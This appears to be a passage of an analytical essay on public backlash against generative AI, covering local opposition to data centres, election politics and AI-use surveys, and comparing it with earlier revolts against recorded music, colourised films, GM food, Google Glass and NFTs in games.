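Opponents have had more success against data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects delayed or abandoned amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. The news site Heatmap found at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

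In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data centre that residents feared would use too much water and electricity in a desert. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis that September, shortly before the council was due to vote. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October.

The totals make these defeats look larger than they are. A delayed project may still go ahead, and some developers apply in several places for a data centre they intend to build only once. After the vote in Tucson, the developer of Project Blue kept working on a version outside the city limits, with a cooling system that used less water. The dollar figures also cover everything a developer hoped to spend over many years, so they can't be compared directly with one year's investment.

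Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $1 trillion worldwide on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. Its economists estimate that construction work linked to data centres has added 319,000 more American jobs since 2022 than the general trend in construction would have produced. In November 2026 American employers overall cut 6,000 jobs, while the building trades most involved in data centres added 8,800. Local opposition has changed where companies build and how long it takes them, but it has not stopped total investment from growing.

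The people who fill council chambers to oppose data centres talk about electricity bills, water, noise, farmland and tax breaks. These objections concern local effects, and many would apply equally to a warehouse or an aluminium smelter. These opponents also have a forum that critics of AI-made culture lack, because nobody has to approve an AI-made song, while a data centre needs land, a power connection and usually a vote by local officials who want to be re-elected.

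Companies have made financial concessions in response to complaints about electricity. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay power rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. Microsoft presented the promise as a response to communities' concerns, so the promise counts as a direct effect of their opposition. Technology companies have made no concession nearly as costly in response to the outcry over AI pictures.

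### Elections and bills

Electricity prices had already influenced voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity companies, each with more than 60% of the vote in a state that usually leans Republican. Both had campaigned against rising bills and criticised the commission's handling of data centres. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, John McAuliff made them a central issue in his campaign and won a seat in the legislature from a Republican.

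The midterms are much weaker evidence. Voters were choosing a Congress with the president's record and the cost of living in mind, not voting on AI. The clearest sign that AI mattered in the campaign is how much companies and investors spent on it. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The two sides were fighting over safety rules and state laws, not art. Yet several of Leading the Future's advertisements in the spring primaries did not mention AI, apparently because its strategists thought that praising AI would win few votes.

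In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data centres until Congress had passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Congress has not passed the proposal. Legislators in New York and several other states had already proposed their own pauses. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez mostly cited jobs, power bills and the influence of very rich companies, and said little about AI-made culture.

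Calls to stop advanced AI come from a different worry, that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. Some people in the arts want to stop more than AI-made songs, but a signature may not show strong commitment, since famous people sign many letters and will.i.am has promoted AI tools for musicians.

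### Do the same people object to both?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who resent AI-made culture are more likely to support pauses in AI development and oppose data centres. If they are, anger over films and posters would be drawing people into a movement that can stop construction. Pollsters have asked about AI-made art, data centres and slowing AI down, but usually in separate surveys, and comparing the totals doesn't show whether the same people gave the hostile answers.

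Dislike of AI-generated content could plausibly increase opposition to data centres. Someone who thinks that AI mostly produces junk will see less reason to accept a higher electricity bill for it, and some campaigners make this argument. But a poll that found a correlation would not settle the matter, because people who distrust large technology companies would probably give hostile answers to every question, whether or not an ugly advertisement had annoyed them. A better test would show some people a notorious piece of AI slop and others a harmless picture, then ask both groups about a data centre in their county.

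The link between the cultural backlash and local opposition to data centres is also probably weak, because the two can involve different people. Someone who opposes a data centre next door may never have heard of Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress, and an illustrator who objects to generative AI may not live near a data centre.

### What the figures can rule out

To estimate the effect of the backlash on AI use, we would need to know how much people would have used AI had nobody objected. Nobody can observe that, and the usual substitutes fail here. Comparing places that had an outcry with similar places that did not is unreliable because people argue about AI online and across borders. Comparing months with and without an outcry is no better, because outcries tend to follow new tools, which also bring in users. Criticism and use can therefore rise together, as they did for ChatGPT in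 March 2025.

Comparing results with earlier forecasts gives partial evidence of whether the backlash slowed adoption. Duolingo's forecast is the best example, because the company made it shortly before the outcry and had strong reasons to get it right. The Census Bureau's survey allows a similar comparison for the whole economy. It asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, and the share now using it is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. If the outcries of 2026 had led many firms to drop their plans, the share would probably have fallen short of the forecast. The comparison can't detect an effect on firms that had already allowed for public hostility when they made their forecast.

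The figures rule out a fall in use, a boycott large enough to interrupt ChatGPT's growth, and the idea that most worried people abstain. The backlash could still have slowed the rise in use. Gallup found that 53% of American employees have used AI at work, but its data can't show whether the share would have been higher without the backlash, for example 60%.

Any such loss is probably largest where other people can see the result. A designer may avoid AI for a poster but use it freely for invoices, and national surveys that ask about "AI" don't distinguish between the two. Even in creative work, though, critics have little evidence that people are abstaining widely, given the growth of AI in advertising and the sales of novels whose authors did not disclose using it.

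Disapproval can also distort surveys of AI use. An employee who thinks colleagues look down on AI users has a reason to say they never use AI, even in an anonymous survey, and an author or game developer has a stronger one. If the backlash makes people hide their use, it would look in the surveys as if they had stopped.

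## What happened in earlier revolts against new technology?

Nobody can know how many people would use generative AI today if no one had objected to it. Earlier backlashes are easier to judge, because enough time has passed to see what the objectors won and whether it lasted. Over the past 120 years, people have objected to recorded music, colourised films, genetically modified food, camera glasses and NFTs in video games. British supermarkets removed genetically modified food from their shelves, while Hollywood directors who opposed colourisation won little more than a disclaimer at the start of some videotapes.

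### What scholars expect of a revolt

The economist Alvin Roth studies trades that other people's disgust prevents. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) begins with a California law against selling horsemeat for people to eat, which voters passed in 1998 by 60% to 40%. Many Californians found it repugnant that anyone else should eat a horse. The law had nothing to do with food safety, and people could still kill horses to make pet food.

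Roth argues that repugnance can block a trade between willing buyers and sellers as firmly as a technical obstacle can. Rules against such trades will probably focus on public places of sale because, as Roth points out, restaurants are easier to regulate than home cooking. Roth warns that repugnance is hard to predict. Many places ban dwarf tossing, in which a large person throws a small one, but wife-carrying races have a world championship. People with money at stake may encourage repugnance to win allies.

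*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently suffered. Lost sales seem to matter much less. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, Brayden King, a professor of management, explained that the typical boycott hardly affects revenue, partly because people keep their shopping habits and partly because the boycotters may never have been customers. However, share prices fell with each day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School of Management.

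One test of King's claim is whether the companies that gave way had received heavy coverage and already had damaged reputations. Most boycotts fail. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* reports that, in a study King worked on, about 22% of 210 boycotts ended with the company giving in.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma examines 600 years of resistance to new technology, from coffee to genetically modified crops. He argues that people often object on moral, health or environmental grounds when deeper economic worries are also at work. In an interview about the book, *When people become innovation's greatest threats* (The Conversation), Juma said that people resist loss rather than newness, whether of income, identity, worldview or power. American legislators, for example, used taxes and labelling rules to try to keep margarine off the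 market.

Juma's account predicts that organised opposition will come from people who expect to lose something and will ease once they share in the gains. This is easiest to test for losses of income, because almost any objection could be explained as a response to a threatened worldview.

None of the three scholars offers a checklist, but their claims suggest five conditions under which a revolt is likely to succeed:

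- **Close substitutes.** People can get much the same thing without the new technology.
- **Few gatekeepers.** A small number of companies or officials can keep it off the market.
- **Organised losers.** A group with money at stake keeps pressing after the public has lost interest.
- **A visible user.** Critics can see who is using the technology and embarrass them.
- **No improvement.** The product stays as bad as it was when people first objected.

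### Recorded music, 1906 to 1909

The bandleader John Philip Sousa was one of the most famous musicians in America when he attacked the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a perforated paper roll. *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (Sousa, 1906) contains several complaints that critics of AI-made songs make now. Sousa argued that machines were replacing "human skill, intelligence, and soul", that children would stop practising, and that music teachers would lose their work. Companies were also selling his marches on discs and rolls without paying for them.

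Only the complaint about payment led to a law. American courts had ruled that a piano roll was part of a machine, not a copy of the music, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 1908. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, shows that Sousa wrote the article mainly for financial reasons, as part of a campaign to change copyright law. A newspaper pointed out at the time that Sousa predicted the ruin of amateur music but asked only for royalties. The record industry noted that his own band made recordings under contract.

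In March 1909, Congress gave composers a right over recordings of their music. They could refuse a first recording, but once they allowed one, anyone else could record the piece by paying two cents per copy (U.S. Congress, *1909 Copyright Act*, 1909). Warfield explains that legislators added this compulsory licence because they feared a monopoly. The Aeolian company, which made player pianos, had been accused of collecting exclusive rights.

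The law did not slow recording, and Americans spent about $106 million on records in 1921. Sousa's band went on recording, mostly for Victor, the company most sympathetic to the composers. The two-cent rate did not change until 1978, by which time inflation had destroyed most of its value, but composers still collect this kind of royalty. The MLC (2026), which collects it from American streaming and download services, has processed more than $4 billion in five years. American piano production peaked in 1909, so Sousa may also have been right about amateurs, although cinema, cars and radio soon competed for people's evenings too.

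### The musicians who stopped recording, 1942 to 1944

The US Copyright Act of 1909 gave nothing to the musicians who played on records. By the 1930s radio stations and venues with jukeboxes were playing records where they might once have hired a band. A court ruled in 1940 that musicians could not stop stations from broadcasting records they had bought. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, then targeted the record companies, and from 1 August 1942 the union's members refused to make records.

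More than 70% of Americans wanted the musicians' recording ban to end, according to a Gallup poll cited in *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), and the press called the union's leader, James Petrillo, "Little Caesar". The government tried to stop the ban in court and failed. The union also ignored the wartime labour board's order to return to work and President Roosevelt's personal appeal to Petrillo in October 1944.

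The union had leverage regardless of public opinion, because the companies needed new records and could not make most of them without its members. The three major companies, Victor, Columbia and Decca, had all stockpiled recordings before the ban (DownBeat, 2024). Decca ran short first. In September 1943 it agreed to pay 2.5% of its gross sales into a union fund (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022). Decca could then release new music while its rivals could not, and Victor and Columbia signed in November 1944.

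The fund collected about $4.5 million by 1947 and spent it on free public concerts. Petrillo had hoped for far more, and Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported his estimate of $4 million a year. In 1947 Congress outlawed such payments to union-controlled funds. The musicians struck again for eleven months in 1948 and got an independent fund to replace it. HITS Daily Double's *MPTF Turns 75* reports that the new fund had distributed roughly $620 million by its 75th anniversary. It was still offering scholarships in 2026.

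Not all musicians regard this as a victory. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), published by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, objects that the strike cost recording musicians millions of dollars in wages and that the royalties then went to the fund instead of the musicians who had played on the records. Mars adds that the shortage of new band recordings helped singers such as Frank Sinatra replace the big bands. Record sales reached a new high in 1947. American broadcast radio still doesn't pay performers for playing their recordings, although the Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* describes repeated bills in Congress that would require it to.

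### Colourised films, 1985 to 1994

In the 1980s companies began adding colour to old black-and-white films by computer. Technicians chose colours for a few frames of a video copy, and the computer carried them through the rest of the shot. Ted Turner, who had bought MGM's film library in 1986, became the best-known customer. Directors objected that the results were ugly and that nobody had consulted the people who made the films. But studios usually owned the copyright, and most directors had no legal say.

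Many viewers liked the colourised versions. A colourised *Miracle on 34th Street* drew higher television ratings in 1985 than earlier black-and-white showings, according to HeinOnline. A Turner executive told the Senate in 1988 that colourised films were reaching five to ten times as many people as before, though the company had an interest in persuading senators of this.

The Directors Guild of America led the campaign in Congress. It expected to lose in the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright, because the film and publishing industries opposed the plan there. The guild's allies instead attached the plan to a spending bill for national parks and forests (Eric Schwartz, *The National Film Preservation Act of 1988*, 1989). An early draft would have let a commission block the sale of altered films and required new titles for colourised ones. In June 1988, with James Stewart in the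 committee room, members voted 25 to 20 to keep the plan in the bill.

Little of the draft was left by September, when President Reagan signed the law. It set up a board to choose up to 25 important films a year for a National Film Registry, and required altered versions of those films to carry a label. Turner's colourised tapes therefore opened with a notice that the director and writers had taken no part in the changes. Audiovisual Identity Database's *Turner Entertainment Co. (Colorized Screen)* reproduces the notice.

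Even the label did not last. In June 1991 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to renew the law without it. In *National Film Preservation Act* (1991), printed in the Congressional Record, he said that Congress had never properly considered labelling, and that the Librarian of Congress was not qualified to judge when somebody had altered a film too much. He wanted the board to concentrate on saving old films from decay. The renewed law, passed in 1992, ordered a national study of film preservation. The registry still adds 25 films a year, though few people remember that it began as a way to fight colourising.

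Turner had largely stopped colourising films by the mid-1990s, but this was probably because the work was expensive and viewers' curiosity had worn off. Legal rights protected individual films better than the outcry did. According to EBSCO, *Citizen Kane* stayed black and white because Turner would have needed permission from Orson Welles's estate. In France, where authors keep a right to object to changes in their work, John Huston's heirs won a ruling in 1991 against a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*. Colourising later returned where it did not override a director's choice. Peter Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), which added colour to footage from the First World War, was widely praised, and people now use AI to colour family photographs.

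### Genetically modified food in Europe, from 1996

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, often so that the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. The first GM food in British shops was a tomato paste that Sainsbury's and Safeway sold from 1996. It was clearly labelled as genetically modified and cost less by weight than ordinary paste. It sold well, at about 1.8 million cans in three years.

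The mood changed quickly. In March 1996 the British government had admitted, after years of assurances that beef was safe, that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from infected meat, so the public had little trust in official promises about food. Unlabelled modified soya then arrived from America, mixed with ordinary soya. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and organic farmers campaigned against it on grounds of health, the environment and the power of companies such as Monsanto. Critics also called the crops unnatural, though Roth notes that people rarely think this of crops modified by traditional breeding.

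In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products. During a newspaper campaign in early 1999, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco promised to do the same, and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed. The tomato paste disappeared too. The outcry led directly to these withdrawals, before any law required them.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Those rules took effect in April 2004 and require a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from a modified crop. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that Europe had delayed approvals without justification, but by then hardly any food manufacturer wanted to print the label.

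More than two decades later, farmers in the EU grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, more than 90% of the maize and soya is modified. But Europe imports some 30 million tonnes of soya a year, most of it modified, and feeds it to farm animals. The meat, milk and eggs from these animals need no GM label, and neither does cheese made with an enzyme from modified microbes. Few products in Europe's shops carry the label because manufacturers avoid the uses that require one.

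European politicians have recently become more willing to accept gene-edited plants. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat plants much like conventional ones if their gene edits are small and could also be produced by ordinary breeding. Food made from these plants would carry no special label. England had opened a similar route to market the month before.

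### Google Glass and its successors

In April 2013 Google began selling Glass, spectacle frames with a tiny screen and a camera, to selected buyers for $1,500. Bystanders objected that a wearer could film them without their noticing. A Seattle bar had banned Glass before Google delivered the first pairs, and people started calling the wearers "Glassholes". Google used the insult in a February 2014 guide that asked wearers not to be creepy or rude. That October the American film studios and cinema owners banned glasses that could record from cinemas.

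Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015 and did not give the hostility as a reason. The device also had a short battery life, few useful functions and a very high price, so it might have failed anyway. Google kept selling a version to factories and hospitals until 2023. Workers there wore the glasses openly to read instructions, rather than among strangers in a bar.

Smart glasses came back in ordinary-looking frames. Since 2021 the company now called Meta has sold camera glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the maker of Ray-Ban, at first for $299. A small light shows when they are recording. EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. People still object to them, and Macquarie Dictionary chose "pervert glasses" as its 2026 word of the year. But wearers are harder to shame now that people can't easily tell who is wearing a camera.

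### NFTs in video games, 2021 to 2022

An NFT (non-fungible token) is an entry in a shared online ledger that records who owns a particular digital item, such as a numbered helmet in a game. Game publishers hoped players would buy and resell these items. Players mostly saw NFTs as another way to charge them for things games already provided, and associated them with scams and wasted electricity.

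The French publisher Ubisoft put NFTs into one of its *Ghost Recon* games in December 2021, and more than nine in ten people who rated the announcement on YouTube disliked it. Ubisoft kept the NFTs but stopped updating the game a few months later. Smaller companies backed down almost immediately. The Ukrainian studio GSC Game World announced NFTs for *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* on 15 December and cancelled them the next day, citing players' feedback. Team17, the publisher of *Worms*, abandoned its plan about as quickly in early 2022. The voice actor Troy Baker also backed out of a venture that sold NFTs of AI-made voices.

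Companies that control game platforms also acted against NFTs. Valve banned games with tradable NFTs from Steam in October 2021, before the biggest rows, and the makers of *Minecraft* rejected NFTs in July 2022. The market was already collapsing by then. Monthly NFT trading fell by about 97% between January and September 2022, so most of these projects would probably have failed within the year anyway. Ubisoft released another NFT game in 2024, which few players noticed. Only five years have passed, so it is too early to say how NFTs will look after ten.

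### The cases side by side

| Revolt | Main objection | Organised actors | What they won | The technology later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music, 1906–1909 | No soul, lost teaching work, no pay for composers | Composers and music publishers | Two cents a copy, under a compulsory licence | Records were a mass market by 1921 |
| Recording ban, 1942–1944 | Records replaced live musicians | American Federation of Musicians | A royalty for a fund that paid for concerts | Record sales and radio play kept growing |
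| Colourised films, 1985–1994 | Ugly, and done without the director's consent | Directors Guild of America | A film registry, and labels for about four years | Rare for classic films, common for old footage and photographs |
| GM food in Europe, from 1996 | Unnatural, risky, controlled by big companies | Environmental groups, organic farmers, then supermarkets | Withdrawal from shops, a halt in approvals, labels | Few labelled foods, but widespread use in animal feed |
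| Google Glass, 2013–2015 | Secret filming | None of any size | Bans in bars and cinemas | Millions of cheaper smart glasses sold each year |
| NFTs in games, 2021–2022 | Greed, scams, wasted energy | None of any size | Cancelled projects, bans on Steam and in *Minecraft* | A small niche after five years |

### Which conditions mattered?

The availability of close substitutes best explains which products people could drive out of ordinary shops. Shoppers who disliked genetically modified tomato paste could buy the unmodified kind, games already had helmets without NFTs, and a phone did nearly everything that Google Glass did. Recorded music had no close substitute, since few families could hire a band for the evening. Colourised films fit this explanation less well. The black-and-white originals were a very close substitute, but Turner kept colourising for years because television audiences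 preferred colour.

Having few gatekeepers helped objectors only when the gatekeepers had a reason to side with them. British supermarkets competed to look trustworthy after the beef scandal, and giving up GM ingredients cost them little. Turner was also a gatekeeper, but he owned the films and earned more from them in colour. The musicians' ban succeeded because there were so few big record companies that one defection put pressure on the others.

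Organised groups that stood to lose from a new technology won payments and laws, but these did not stop the technology. Composers got a two-cent royalty, musicians got a fund, and directors got a label. The quickest retreats came over Glass and NFTs, where no union or trade association led the campaign. Juma's claim is therefore better at explaining who negotiates a settlement than which products fail. The GM case is a partial exception, because environmental groups with little income at stake did much of the organising. Juma could answer that they were defending a worldview, but that would make the theory hard to refute.

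Shaming worked best when critics could identify who was using or selling the technology. Google Glass wearers had a camera on their faces, and game publishers had to announce their NFTs to sell them. Shaming could not make people give up the gramophone, which was in millions of homes.

How long opponents' victories lasted depended on whether the technology improved. Customers came back to smart glasses when they became cheaper and less conspicuous. Gene editing was a version of genetic modification that European politicians could defend. Game publishers never found a use for NFTs that ordinary players wanted.

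The cases support Roth's claim that some people's dislike of a product can keep willing buyers from getting it, since British shops dropped a genetically modified product that had sold well. They also suggest that restrictions end up applying mainly where products are sold to the public, because Europe requires labels on modified food in shops but not on milk from cows that ate modified soya. But Roth's account does little to explain the musicians' ban, whose supporters did not object to people listening to records at home.

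These cases give King's findings mixed support. Heavy coverage preceded the supermarkets' withdrawals and the cancelled NFT projects, as King would predict. King would also expect companies with damaged reputations to give in more readily, but Ubisoft, which had a workplace harassment scandal in 2020, held out, while the well-liked GSC took only a day to give in. Two companies are too few to settle the question. Petrillo's musicians won despite terrible coverage, but King studied customer boycotts, not strikes.

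Six cases are too few to separate conditions that often occur together, and these six are famous because people fought over them. A list of technologies that people disliked for a month and then accepted would be much longer and would make revolts look weaker.

### How does generative AI compare?

Generative AI clearly meets one of the five conditions, because well-organised groups stand to lose from it. Record companies, screenwriters and actors can bargain and lobby for years. Illustrators and translators have the same grievance but far less power.

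Some uses of generative AI have close substitutes. A company can film its Christmas advertisement with real people, as Coca-Cola did in 2026, and a publisher can pay an illustrator. These substitutes take longer and cost much more, whereas non-GM tomato paste cost only slightly more than the GM kind. Someone who wants a free picture of their dog in the style of a favourite film has hardly any substitute.

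Only a few platforms, such as Steam, Spotify and Amazon, could each shut out a great deal of AI-made work, and they also earn money from it. None of them can stop people from making it. Several companies publish AI models that anyone can download and run, so no regulator or strike could cut off the supply in the way Decca's rivals feared in 1943.

The biggest difference between the musicians' ban and artists' campaigns against AI training is that record companies needed musicians to keep performing. AI developers have already copied a huge number of songs, books and pictures, and artists can't take those back by stopping work. Film studios are more like the old record companies because they still need actors for most roles, and the unions have used that need in negotiating their contracts.

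Generative AI does not meet the condition about improvement. Its pictures and voices have become much more convincing since 2022, and costs have fallen, so in this respect it resembles recorded music more than NFTs. Like Sousa, its critics complain about both soul and payment, and of the two, payment is the one legislators know how to deal with. In December 2025, an Indian government paper proposed a compulsory licence for AI training that would work much like the one Congress gave the record companies in 1909.

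Generative AI differs most from the earlier cases in how easily people can hide that they use it. Viewers could see that *Casablanca* had been colourised, drinkers in a bar could see that someone was wearing Google Glass, and GSC could hardly have sold players NFTs without telling them. Critics can still shame a famous brand that announces its AI advertisement, but they often can't tell whether a novel, a product photograph or a background track was made with AI. A user who fears criticism can therefore keep using AI and say nothing.

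When people can't see who uses a technology, they guess, and some of the shame falls on people who never used it. Moderators have banned a human painter whose work looked like AI. Smart glasses were easier to spot, and no Seattle bar threw out a customer for wearing ordinary glasses.

Genetically modified ingredients in food are the nearest parallel, because shoppers can't see or taste them either. Laboratories often can't find any modified DNA in refined soya oil, so its label depends on records instead of a test. Since 2004, European rules have required each trader to tell the next one in writing whether a crop was modified. This works because soya passes through a limited number of ports, mills and wholesalers, which keep accounts and which inspectors can visit. A picture made on a home computer has no such records. Europe and China now require hidden marks to try to provide them, but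 users can remove the marks or choose a tool that never adds them.
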